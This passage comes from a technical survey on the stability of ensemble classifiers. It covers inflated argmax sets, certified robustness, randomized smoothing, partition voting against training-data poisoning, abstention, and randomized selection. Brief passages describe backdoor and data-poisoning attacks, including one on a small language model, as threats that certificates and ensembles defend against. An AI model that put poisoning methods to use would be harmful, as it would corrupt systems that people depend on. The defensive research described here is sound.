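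The defence works for a single retraining but not for a long series. "Coat" is compatible with "coat or dress", which is compatible with "dress", so a model could move from "coat" to "dress" over successive retrainings without contradicting its previous answer. A rule that always returned every label would also pass the test, so stability means little without a check on set size.

Edelhertz and colleagues compare three ways to measure the instability between two sets. The first only asks whether they share a label. The overlap measure divides the number of shared labels by the size of the smaller set, and the Jaccard measure divides it by the number of different labels in the two sets together. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the instability:

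| First set | Second set | Any shared label | Overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | Dress | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coat | Coat, dress | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Coat, dress | Dress, shirt | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The choice of measure decides whether the inflated argmax looks like a success. These are the results for subbagged neural networks in the cause-of-death study, after the deletion of one record:

| Measure | Mean, argmax | Mean, inflated | Worst case, argmax | Worst case, inflated |
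|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared label | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.908 | 0.002 |
| Overlap | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.908 | 0.022 |
| Jaccard | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.908 | 0.493 |

The inflated argmax didn't reduce mean instability on the Jaccard measure, which counts adding or removing a second label as an instability of one half. If most changes were of this kind, a mean of 0.012 implies that the exact set changed in about 2.4% of comparisons, while the single label changed in 1.1%. The set would then have changed about twice as often as the single label, as expected with two boundaries instead of one, but the changes would have been smaller.

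Edelhertz and colleagues usually recommend the overlap measure, because it doesn't penalize a difference in set size and users can track that separately. This is reasonable if a second label merely adds a caveat, but too lenient if it triggers something like an extra medical test or a delay to a loan, because a tiny change in the scores then determines who is affected.

Even by the overlap measure, subbagging first isn't always best. The table shows worst-case instability with the inflated argmax:

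| Model | Without subbagging | With subbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.952 | 0.022 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.024 | 0.182 |
| Logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.285 |

The theorem requires steady scores, but they don't have to come from subbagging. Naive Bayes and logistic regression already had steady scores, so the inflated argmax worked better for them without subbagging, which adds sampling noise.

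The share of deaths with a correct single label also fell more than the share of clothing photographs did, because more cases were ambiguous. For subbagged gradient boosting, it fell from 56.8% to 50.5%.

### Lists and rankings

The same trade-off appears when a system must choose several items. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) extends the inflated argmax to choosing the $k$ best items. The resulting method, inflated top-$k$, keeps the $k-1$ highest-scoring items and applies the inflated argmax to the rest, so it also returns every item whose score is close to earning the last place. If the scores move by less than $\varepsilon$, the old and new lists share at least $k$ items.

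They tested it on film ratings from Netflix. For each of 100 random samples of 1,000 users, they listed the 20 films with the highest average ratings, then removed one user at a time. The ordinary top 20 changed in 12% of removals on average, and in 85% for the worst sample. With the inflated version and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the lists before and after a removal shared fewer than 20 films in 0.9% of removals on average, and in 3.8% for the worst sample. The inflated lists contained 21.2 films on average.

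The average Jaccard similarity between the exact lists, where 1 means identical, rose only from 0.988 to 0.991. If each change to an inflated list added or removed one film, the inflated lists changed in about a fifth of removals, more often than the ordinary top 20 did. A film can still drop off the end of the list while 20 others stay on it.

Liang and colleagues also define an inflated full ranking, which can return several orders of all the items. An order qualifies if, at every position, the next item belongs to the inflated argmax of the remaining items. In a simulation that ranked five features by importance, the worst-case share of deletions that left no order in common before and after fell from 78% to 12%. The method returned 1.76 orders on average.

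### When the scores themselves jump

The inflated argmax does little for hard voting, because the vote shares it takes as input can themselves jump. In the seven-member example, a shift of 0.001 in two members' scores changed the votes for A, B and C from 3–2–2 to 3–4–0. If the vote shares serve as scores, they move a distance of 0.40. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the rule returns only A before the change and only B after it. An $\varepsilon$ large enough to handle a jump of this size would make the rule return several labels for many ordinary votes.

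Tree ensembles can have the same problem. If a small change moves the input across a threshold and shifts the averaged scores by more than $\varepsilon$, the old and new sets may share no labels.

### When someone must choose one label

The returned set always contains the highest-scoring label. If a program then picks that label from the set, the result is the same as the ordinary argmax and has the same jump.

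A fixed preference for one label moves the jump instead of removing it. Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose set includes "approve". With $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is the same as lowering the cut-off for the average approval score from 0.5 to about 0.482. The loan applicant whose average fell from 0.507 to 0.497 is now approved both times, but applicants with averages of 0.483 and 0.481 receive different decisions. The lender may have good reasons to give applicants the benefit of the doubt, but doing so does not make its decisions more stable.

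If a person chooses from the set, the result depends on what that person knows. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extremes: an expert who recognizes the correct label whenever the set contains it, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. For the subbagged neural networks in the cause-of-death study, the inflated argmax returned a set containing the correct cause for 61.0% of deaths, including 57.0% where it returned only that cause. The expert would therefore be right 61.0% of the time. If the larger sets all had two labels, the guesser would be right 59.0% of the time, as often as the ordinary argmax, and might give a different answer each time for the same death.

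Real people probably fall between the two. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from a set of suggested labels. Those sets came from conformal prediction, which builds sets to contain the correct label with a chosen probability. The inflated argmax guarantees only that its sets will be stable, and in the cause-of-death study, its sets left out the correct cause for 39% of deaths. Neither Soloff and colleagues nor Edelhertz and colleagues tested whether people who choose from these sets make steadier decisions.

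Some tasks allow more than one label. An online shop can list a garment under both "coats" and "dresses". In the protein study, the two leading networks differed by one link, so returning both showed the researchers which link to test next. But a loan application needs a single decision, and returning both "approve" and "refuse" leaves it undecided.

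## Can an ensemble be proved safe against small changes?

Many of an ensemble's individual decisions can be proved safe against small changes, but never all of them. For a given input, researchers can sometimes prove that no change of a particular kind, such as altered pixels or altered training records, can alter the label if the change is below a certain size. They call such a proof a certificate.

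### How far the scores must move

Suppose soft voting over $m$ members gives "coat" an average score $g$ higher than that of "dress". If we subtract each member's score for "dress" from its score for "coat", the differences add up to $mg$, so "dress" can catch up only if changes in the scores reduce this total by at least $mg$.

The earlier limit of half the gap, $g/2$, applies when every score can change, however many members there are. If only one member's scores change, that member's difference must shrink by $mg$ before the decision can flip.

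| Case | Gap | Needed if every score moves | Needed if one member's difference moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trees, input $x_1$ | 0.0033 | 0.0017 | 0.01 |
| Clear photograph of a coat | 0.65 | 0.325 | 1.95 |

In the second case, three members each give 0.80 to "coat", 0.15 to "dress" and 0.05 to "shirt". No single member can change this decision. A member's difference starts at 0.65 and can't go below −1, so it can fall by only 1.65. The ensemble would still return "coat" even if one member were certain of "dress".

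Adding members gives an ensemble more protection against one faulty member, but not against a shift shared by all of them. With 100 members and a gap of 0.05, one member's difference would have to move by 5 to produce a tie, which is impossible for probabilities. But a tie also results if every member's score for the leading class falls by 0.025 and its score for the runner-up rises by 0.025. Members that learned from the same data may well shift together when a shop changes its camera, so half the gap is the safer figure to rely on.

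### From scores to inputs

To turn a gap in scores into a safe distance between inputs, we need to know how fast the scores can change. If no member's score changes by more than $L$ for each unit of change in the input, the average score doesn't either. The gap then shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit, and the label can't change within a distance of

$$\frac{g}{2L}.$$

Suppose a lender knows that each member's score for "approve" changes by at most 0.05 for every 1,000 of income. An applicant with an average score of 0.80 has a gap of 0.60, so no income change below 6,000 can reverse the approval. For the applicant whose average was 0.507, the guarantee covers only income changes below about 130.

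Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a sharper version for Euclidean (straight-line) distance. If $L$ limits how far the whole list of scores can move, the 2 in the formula becomes $\sqrt{2}$. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes another refinement, which calculates a separate constant for each pair of labels. A label close behind the winner may still be harmless if the difference between their scores changes slowly.

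A large gap offers little protection if small changes to the input change the scores a lot. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) therefore compares members by their gap relative to their sensitivity to the input. It also notes that averaging a few models with equal weights may not produce the most robust combination.

$L$ is hard to find. Most ordinary neural networks have a finite constant, but nobody knows its exact value after training. Multiplying the constants of the network's layers gives an upper limit, but it is usually so high that the safe distance is tiny. Brau and colleagues survey networks designed so that every layer's constant is at most 1. A single run of such a network gives both the label and a safe distance. Attention layers, a central part of most language models, have no finite constant. Decision trees don't either, which is why checking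 them requires a search through their thresholds.

These networks give up some accuracy for their guarantees. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares several on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a distance of 108/255, or about 0.42 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an older network called AOL had the highest share of test images on which it was both correct and provably safe, at 49.0%. But it labelled only 71.6% of the unchanged images correctly. Training larger versions of LipNeXt on extra data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered the share of images with a certificate.

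### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works even when $L$ is unknown or infinite. A program makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel, and runs the classifier on each copy. The most common label becomes the decision.

Suppose the classifier gives its most common label with probability $p_A$ and the next most common with probability $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the decision stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

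$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, $R$ is about 0.013.

The two-label case shows where the formula comes from. If 90% of the noisy copies are labelled "coat", the worst case is a straight boundary at right angles to the direction in which the input moves. That boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the input, a distance of 0.64. Until the input has moved that far, more than half of its noisy copies stay on the "coat" side. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger distance, because a classifier with exactly this boundary would change its majority label just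 beyond 0.64.

Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz method, because $R$ is again a gap divided by a maximum rate of change. Even if the original classifier jumps, noise spreads each jump out, so $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The difference between two labels' $\Phi^{-1}$ values therefore shrinks by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit, and dividing that difference by $2/\sigma$ gives $R$.

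The certificate applies only to the vote over noisy copies. A lender who certifies that vote but then runs the original ensemble without noise has no guarantee.

Stronger noise allows larger certificates but makes the image harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ was correct on 67% of unaltered images, and both correct and certified at a distance of 0.5 on 49%. With $\sigma=1$, it was correct on 44% of unaltered images, and both correct and certified at a distance of 3 on 12%. A change of distance 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of 255 brightness levels.

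### Smoothing an ensemble

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, applied smoothing to a soft-voting ensemble. Its members were neural networks that differed only in their random seeds. Noise pushes each member's scores around in a slightly different way, so averaging cancels some of the effect. If the effects on any two members have correlation $\zeta$, averaging $k$ members multiplies the variance of one label's lead over another by

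$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}.$$

Suppose there are two labels and each member's lead for "coat" follows a normal curve across the noisy copies, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single member labels 84% of the copies "coat", which gives $R=0.50$ when $\sigma=0.5$. With ten members and $\zeta=0.5$, the variance falls to 0.55, the share labeled "coat" rises to 91% and $R$ rises to 0.67. Infinitely many members would raise $R$ only to 0.71.

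If the members' mean lead favours the wrong label, the same averaging makes that label more common and gives it a larger certificate. Brau and colleagues emphasize that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that are both correctly labelled and provably safe at a given distance.

Horváth and colleagues report that ensembles of three to ten networks had an average certified distance 5% to 21% larger than that of their best member, although their table shows a gain of only 3% for one training method on CIFAR-10. Three to five networks gave most of the improvement. In a calculation for one image, replacing a single network with 50 raised the expected certified distance by 191%, while keeping one network and using 50 times as many noisy copies of the image raised it by 28%.

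A more recent method, *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026), trains five networks to imitate the probabilities of another network, then combines them by limiting the influence of outliers or giving more weight to the more robust members. On CIFAR-10, its best version reached a certified accuracy of 51% at a distance of 0.5, compared with 37% for one smoothed network and 46% for SWEEN, an older ensemble method.

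But this doesn't put CEAR ahead of the ensembles from 2021, which Sadig and colleagues left out of their comparison. The two studies can be compared at $\sigma=0.5$, where both report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Study and model | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.50 | Distance 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth, one network, noise training | 54.2% | 42.2% | 22.0% |
| Horváth, ten networks, noise training | 60.4% | 49.8% | 29.8% |
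| Horváth, one network, consistency training | 54.8% | 48.8% | 36.0% |
| Horváth, ten networks, consistency training | 59.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% |
| Sadig, one network | 55% | 38% | 15% |
| Sadig, SWEEN | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Sadig, best version of CEAR | 58% | 44% | 25% |

Consistency training rewards a network for treating different noisy copies of an image alike. At a distance of 1, a single network trained this way did better than ten trained without it, and better than CEAR. The comparison is rough, since Horváth and colleagues tested only 500 images and used twice as many networks. Still, it suggests that training the members to handle noise can matter more than adding members.

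Certificates from smoothing also take a lot of computation, because a program can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Horváth and colleagues labelled 100 noisy copies to choose a candidate label, then 100,000 more to find a value that $p_A$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If that value isn't above one half, the program gives no answer. Even if all 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the value is about 0.99993, so no certificate can exceed 3.81 times $\sigma$. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

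An ensemble multiplies this computation by its number of members unless it stops early. Horváth and colleagues stopped sampling once they had enough evidence to certify a chosen distance, and skipped the remaining members when the first few agreed. For some distances, this cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 55. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. The method avoids much of the sampling by approximating the network with a linear function near each input.

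### Certified members, uncertified ensemble

Combining members that each have a valid certificate doesn't always produce a valid certificate for the ensemble. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows this for cascades, which run their members in a fixed order and return the label of the first one that has a certificate for the input. The designers of cascades had assumed that this member's certificate also covered the cascade.

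Suppose member 1 has no certificate for a photograph, but member 2 has one for "coat". The cascade returns "coat" and counts it as certified. For a slightly brighter version of the photograph, member 1 may have a certificate for "dress". The cascade then returns "dress" because member 1 now decides, even though neither member's certificate was wrong.

Voting avoids this problem if the ensemble counts certificates correctly. If four of seven members each have a certificate for "coat" at the same distance, no change within that distance can take away any of those four votes, so "coat" keeps its majority whatever the other three members do. Mangal and colleagues prove that a weighted version of voting preserves the members' guarantees.

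### Changed training data

A vote can also be proved safe against changes in the training data if each record influences only one member. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed calculation on each record to assign it to one of several separate parts. It then trains one member on each part and uses hard voting.

Adding or removing a record changes one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and shrinks the gap by two. If the winner has $n_A$ votes and another label has $n_B$, that label can't win after

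$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

such changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. The value of $t$ is 1 if the other label would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. The guarantee for the decision is the smallest result among all the other labels.

Suppose 32 of 50 members vote for "coat", 12 for "dress" and 6 for "shirt". If ten members switched from "coat" to "dress", the two would tie at 22 votes each. The decision therefore survives any ten changed votes if "coat" wins ties, and any nine if "dress" does. For the earlier 3–2–2 vote, the formula gives zero.

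Altering an existing record can count as two changes, because the new version may belong in a different part. If only labels can change and the division ignores them, each altered record counts once. Members can then also learn general features from all the images, since the images themselves are trustworthy. The difference is large on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images:

| Change | Members | Average member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Changes tolerated for at least half of test images |
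|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added or removed images | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Added or removed images | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Altered labels | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| Altered labels | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| Altered labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

An ensemble with more members can have a larger vote gap, but each member learns from fewer records. When images could be added or removed, the resulting loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of a larger gap.

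This guarantee covers every choice of records, including the most influential ones, which the subbagging guarantee leaves out. The vote-gap argument doesn't work for subbagging with half the data, because each record reaches about half the members and could change all their votes. In general, if one altered record can reach $d$ members, the tolerance falls to about the vote gap divided by $2d$. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) accounts for this for data that form a network of linked objects, where changing one object may affect several parts.

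The formula is often too cautious because it assumes that one altered label is enough to change a member's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many altered labels each member can withstand, then find the combination of members that would flip the decision with the fewest altered labels. Suppose "coat" leads "dress" by eight votes to two and wins ties. Four members would have to switch to "dress" for it to win, so the formula guarantees safety against three altered labels. If switching each member takes 30 altered labels, the ensemble can tolerate 119.

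This made large ensembles look less necessary. For one type of model on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten members tolerated 219 altered labels for half of the correctly classified images, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the ensemble made by dividing the data. Levine and Feizi's figure of 392 came from different models, so these results don't replace it. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide neural networks but only approximate for real ones.

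*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical argument for dividing the data. If the conjecture is true and the members learn from as little data as possible, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. But a constant factor can still allow differences as large as those Mohgaonkar and colleagues found.

Ensembles may also withstand attacks that no certificate covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that altered 10% of a small language model's training data to make the model mention chosen subjects. At the lower of two randomness settings, the attack succeeded in 9% to 36% of cases against a single model, depending on the subject, and in less than 2% against an ensemble of 20. A vote among 20 members can guarantee safety against at most ten altered records, so the vote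 gap cannot explain this result. A different attack might succeed more often.

### What certificates leave uncovered

A certificate for one kind of change may offer little protection against another. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that a guarantee for Euclidean distance can be converted into one for the largest change in any pixel. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a distance of 0.64 allows every value to change by almost 3 of 255 brightness levels. Rotating the photograph by a few degrees can change many values by much more, though it still shows the same coat. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists separate versions of smoothing for rotations, shifts and poisoned training data.

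Safety is harder still to prove when an attacker changes both the training data and the input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the training data so that a hidden pattern in a later input triggers the wrong label. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the protection of partition voting to such attacks, but only by assuming that the pattern wouldn't work without the altered training data.

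Cases close to the boundary can't have useful certificates. If a classifier gives different labels to two inputs less than a distance $r$ apart, neither can be certified at $r$. Every classifier that uses more than one label on a connected input space has such pairs, however small $r$ is. Better training can move the boundary away from real cases but can't remove it, so someone must still decide how to handle uncertified cases, such as by having a person review them.

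Requiring a certificate of a fixed size also creates a new boundary. If a lender automatically accepts only decisions that are safe against income changes of 2,000, it treats applicants with safe distances of 1,999 and 2,001 differently. Reporting the distance is more informative because the Lipschitz formula's safe distance changes by no more than the input does, so it shrinks gradually to zero as an applicant approaches the decision boundary, even though the label still jumps there.

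## Should an ensemble abstain or choose at random near a tie?

When two labels nearly tie, an ensemble can pass the case to a person or draw the label at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. A person may be able to settle the case using information the models lack. A random draw needs no reviewer and can give similar cases similar chances, but some people will get the unfavorable label by chance.

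### Abstaining by gap or by test

The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the gap is below a threshold $t$. With $t=0.04$, both inputs in the three-tree example go to a reviewer, because their gaps are 0.0033. The ensemble can switch directly from "coat" to "dress" only if the lead of "coat" falls from at least $t$ to at most $-t$, which requires at least one of their two average scores to move by at least $t$.

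Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, replace the gap threshold with a statistical test on votes. They train several neural networks independently, count the votes for the two leading labels, and calculate the probability that fair coin flips would give a split at least as uneven. The ensemble returns the label with the most votes if that probability is at most $\alpha$, and abstains otherwise.

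For any input, such an ensemble has at most an $\alpha$ chance of returning a label other than the one its training procedure produces most often. This guarantees only consistency, since the most common label can still be wrong.

With $\alpha=0.05$, five networks can never pass the test, because a fair coin gives a 5–0 split in one direction or the other 6.25% of the time. The table shows how many votes larger ensembles need if only two labels receive any, and how often they abstained on three datasets when the networks differed in their random seeds:

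| Networks | Votes needed | German Credit | Adult | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29.1% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 15 | 12 | 20.5% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 16.5% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

In groups of 24 single networks, at least two networks disagreed on 57% of the German Credit test cases, and on 4% to 10% of cases in the other six datasets. Black and colleagues found no case in which two selective ensembles gave different labels. Ensembles of five networks always abstained, so they could not give different labels. The result is also unsurprising for ensembles of ten, because even when each network is equally likely to vote either way, two such ensembles would return opposite labels only about once in 4,300 comparisons.

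Abstaining reduces the number of correct answers an ensemble gives. On German Credit, an ordinary vote among 20 networks was correct in 74.7% of cases. The selective version, which could abstain, was correct in 66.4% of all cases, or about 80% of those it decided.

### The new boundary

These results don't count a case as a disagreement when one ensemble decides it and another abstains. With ten networks, a single changed vote can turn a 9–1 decision into an 8–2 abstention. If each network has an 85% chance of voting to approve an applicant, an ensemble of ten reaches at least nine approvals about 54% of the time, so two independently trained ensembles differ about half the time on whether this applicant needs a review.

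Under the gap rule, too, a small score change can alter the outcome. If a lender reviews every applicant whose average score for approval is between 0.48 and 0.52, an applicant with 0.5201 gets a loan at once and one with 0.5199 has to wait. Like returning two labels, abstention replaces one boundary between opposite answers with two milder ones, each between an answer and a review. The harm from waiting depends on the review, since a five-minute check hardly matters to the applicant but a six-week one could make them lose the house they wanted to buy.

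### Reviewing unsteady predictions

An ensemble can have a comfortable gap and still be close to a boundary, if its members' scores change quickly around the input. Banerjee and colleagues therefore combine two quantities into one consistency score. For a task with two labels, let $f_k(x)$ be the probability that member $k$ gives to one of them, and $\bar f(x)$ the average over $M$ members. A program picks $S$ random points $v_j$ at a fixed small distance from the input and calculates

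$$c(x)=\left|\bar f(x)-\tfrac12\right|-\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\left|f_k(x)-f_k(v_j)\right|.$$

The first term is the ensemble's margin, which is half the gap. The second term is a penalty equal to the average amount by which a member's prediction changes nearby. If the average prediction is 0.80 and members' predictions typically change by 0.10, the score is $0.30-0.10=0.20$. The case goes to a reviewer if the score is below a chosen threshold $\beta$. The penalty is conservative because it counts members' changes even when they cancel in the average.

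Banerjee and colleagues prove that a small ensemble's score is close to the score of the whole population of near-equal models, under four assumptions. The members are independent draws from that population. Every model's prediction for the input is within $\varepsilon_2$ of the population's average. Near the input, no prediction changes by more than $\eta$ times the distance moved, which is $\sigma$ for the random points. And the population's own score for the input is already at least $\beta$. The ensemble's score is then at least $\beta-\varepsilon_1$ with probability at least

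$$1-2e^{-M\varepsilon_1^2/8\varepsilon_2^2}-2e^{-S\varepsilon_1^2/8\eta^2\sigma^2}-2e^{-M\varepsilon_1^2/8\eta^2\sigma^2}.$$

The bound is very loose for ensembles of practical size. With $\varepsilon_1=0.01$, the value in the experiments, and predictions within 0.1 of their average, it takes about 3,000 models to bring the first subtracted term down to 5%. The last assumption also limits the theorem to cases that don't need review, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small ensemble will flag the doubtful ones.

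The researchers trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether film reviews were positive (the SST-2 dataset) and whether two sentences meant the same thing (MRPC). They trained a third, T0, to predict from table rows written out as text whether someone earned over $50,000 (Adult) or would open a term deposit (Bank). For each combination of model and dataset, they kept 100 versions that differed only in random seed and had error rates within three percentage points of the best. They then drew 500 ensembles of each size, from one model up to 10 or 30, and compared them with the full set of 100.

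These shares of all test cases are sums of the audit outcomes they report for five combinations. A missed error is a wrong label that nobody reviewed, and a needless review is a review of a correct label.

| Task and model | Missed errors: 1 model | 10 | 100 | Needless reviews: 1 model | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT | 6.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 12.4% | 19.5% | 25.3% |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | 6.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 15.1% | 19.6% |
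| SST-2, BERT | 3.2% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 14.0% | 18.2% |
| Bank, T0 | 10.2% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% | 22.7% |
| Adult, T0 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 15.3% | 17.7% | 23.0% |

Larger ensembles missed fewer errors, partly because they sent more cases to review. When confident models disagree, their average moves towards one half, which lowers the confidence score. On MRPC, a single BERT model sent 21% of cases to review, an ensemble of ten sent 31% and an ensemble of all 100 sent 38%. A fairer test would give the single model a stricter threshold, so that it sent as many cases to review as the ensemble.

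Comparing ensembles of 10 to 100 models suggests that a small change in the threshold may also change how many cases go to review. The smaller ensembles had a threshold 0.01 lower than the full set's. With 30 BERT models, the share of MRPC cases sent to review was seven percentage points lower than with all 100, even though the scores should be close. If the lower threshold explains most of that difference, many cases lay within 0.01 of the review threshold.

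It is also unclear how much the nearby points add to the plain margin. Banerjee and colleagues checked how well each measure tracked disagreement among the 100 models. With ten BERT models on MRPC, the rank correlation was 0.893 for the consistency score and 0.884 for the margin alone. With ten T0 models on Adult, the margin alone did slightly better, at 0.869 against 0.865. They did not run the review experiment with the margin alone, so a simple threshold on the margin might have worked nearly as well.

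The score also misses errors on which the models agree. On the Bank data, even with all 100 models, it missed 29% of the ensemble's errors.

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the reviewer always finds the correct label, which matters a great deal for hard cases. In the 38% of MRPC cases that the 100 BERT models sent to review, the models were wrong about a third of the time. A reviewer who is wrong in 10% of those cases would reduce the overall error rate from 14.4% to 5.5%. One who is wrong in a third of them would delay decisions without reducing the error rate.

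### Drawing the label at random

The alternative is to let the scores set each label's chance. A common formula is the softmax, which gives label $i$ with average score $w_i$ the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{w_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{w_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. At $\tau=0.05$, averages of 0.4000 and 0.3967 give the top two labels odds of about 52 to 48. After the small change in the three-tree example, the odds reverse to 48 to 52. A clear photograph of a coat, with averages of 0.80 for "coat" and 0.15 for "dress", has about a two-in-a-million chance of being labeled "dress".

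*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that no probability can change by more than $1/(2\tau)$ times the largest change in any score. Raising a label's score increases its probability $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)/\tau$, and lowering all the other scores equally has the same effect. The combined rate, $2p(1-p)/\tau$, is largest at $p=1/2$, where it equals $1/(2\tau)$. At $\tau=0.05$, the limit is ten times the largest change in score. Between the two inputs in the three-tree example, no average score changed by more than 0.0067, so no label's probability could change by more than 0.067. The largest actual change was about 0.034.

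Choosing at random loses little accuracy if the scores are calibrated. With two labels, choosing the lower-scoring one reduces the chance of being right by exactly the gap between their scores, and the draw rarely selects it when the gap is large. At $\tau=0.05$, the expected loss per case is at most 1.4 percentage points.

Similar cases now get similar chances, which is what individual fairness requires, but they may not get the same label. If the program draws a separate random number for each of the two inputs in the three-tree example, they receive different labels about half the time. Using the same number for both would reduce this to about 3%. But a shared number acts as a fixed cut-off for everyone in the batch, so people whose scores fall just either side of it still get different labels.

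The draw also has to happen only once for each applicant. An applicant with a 48% chance of approval who can reapply freely will probably succeed within two attempts. A lender could prevent this by storing one random number for each person. Calculating the number from the application's contents would not work, because a trivial edit would produce a new draw.

### Lotteries with and without jumps

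Even when selection is random, a small change in score can cause a large jump in the chance of being selected. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, study research funders that use lotteries, such as the Swiss National Science Foundation. Most fund the best proposals, reject the weakest and draw lots with equal chances among those in between. In one example, eight proposals compete for two awards. The best is certain to win one, and the next two each have a one-half chance of winning the other. Raising a single review by one point brings a fourth proposal into the lottery and increases its chance from zero to one third. In data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss funder, a one-point change in one review could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs.

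Goldberg and colleagues call a selection rule $L$-smooth if the changes in all candidates' chances add up to at most $L$ times the total change in the review scores. Their Clipped Linear Lottery meets this condition. It gives a candidate with average review score $u_i$ the chance

$$p_i=\min\{1,\max\{0,\,wu_i+b\}\},$$

where $b$ makes the chances add up to the number of awards. If each candidate has $r$ reviews, setting the slope $w$ to $Lr/2$ guarantees $L$-smoothness. The division by two is necessary because a change in one candidate's score also shifts $b$, and so everyone else's chances.

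Smoothness somewhat reduces the quality of the selection. Suppose a funder picks 20 of 100 proposals, each with five reviews scored from 0 to 1, and sets $L=1$. The expected total score, out of a possible 20, is at most 1.6 points lower than that of the top 20 proposals. Goldberg and colleagues also prove that every equally smooth rule loses at least 1.28 points in its worst case, so this rule is close to the best possible. A lottery with equal chances for all 100 proposals could lose 16 points.

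An ensemble can use the same formula to choose one label, with labels as the candidates and average scores in place of reviews. With a slope of 10, the chances in the three-tree example are again about 52 to 48. The clipped rule gives the third class no chance, while the softmax gives it about 1%. With two labels, the leading label's chance rises gradually to 100% as the gap grows to 0.1 and stays there for larger gaps, so it does not jump where the random choice ends. Like the softmax guarantee, however, this one only limits how much the chances change for a given change in the scores, so if a tree ensemble's scores jump, the chances can jump too.

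Random selection can also protect a statistical guarantee. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) considers several prediction sets, each of which misses the correct answer with probability at most $\alpha$. Always picking the smallest can break that guarantee, because a set may be small precisely when it is wrong. If the set is instead chosen at random, and no set's selection probability is ever more than twice its probability under some fixed distribution, the chosen set misses with probability at most $2\alpha$. For users who can't accept a random answer, Hegazy and colleagues return every label for which the sets containing it have a combined selection probability of at least one half. This doubles the error bound again, to $4\alpha$, and labels can enter or leave the answer abruptly as their combined probability crosses one half.

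### Who bears the cost

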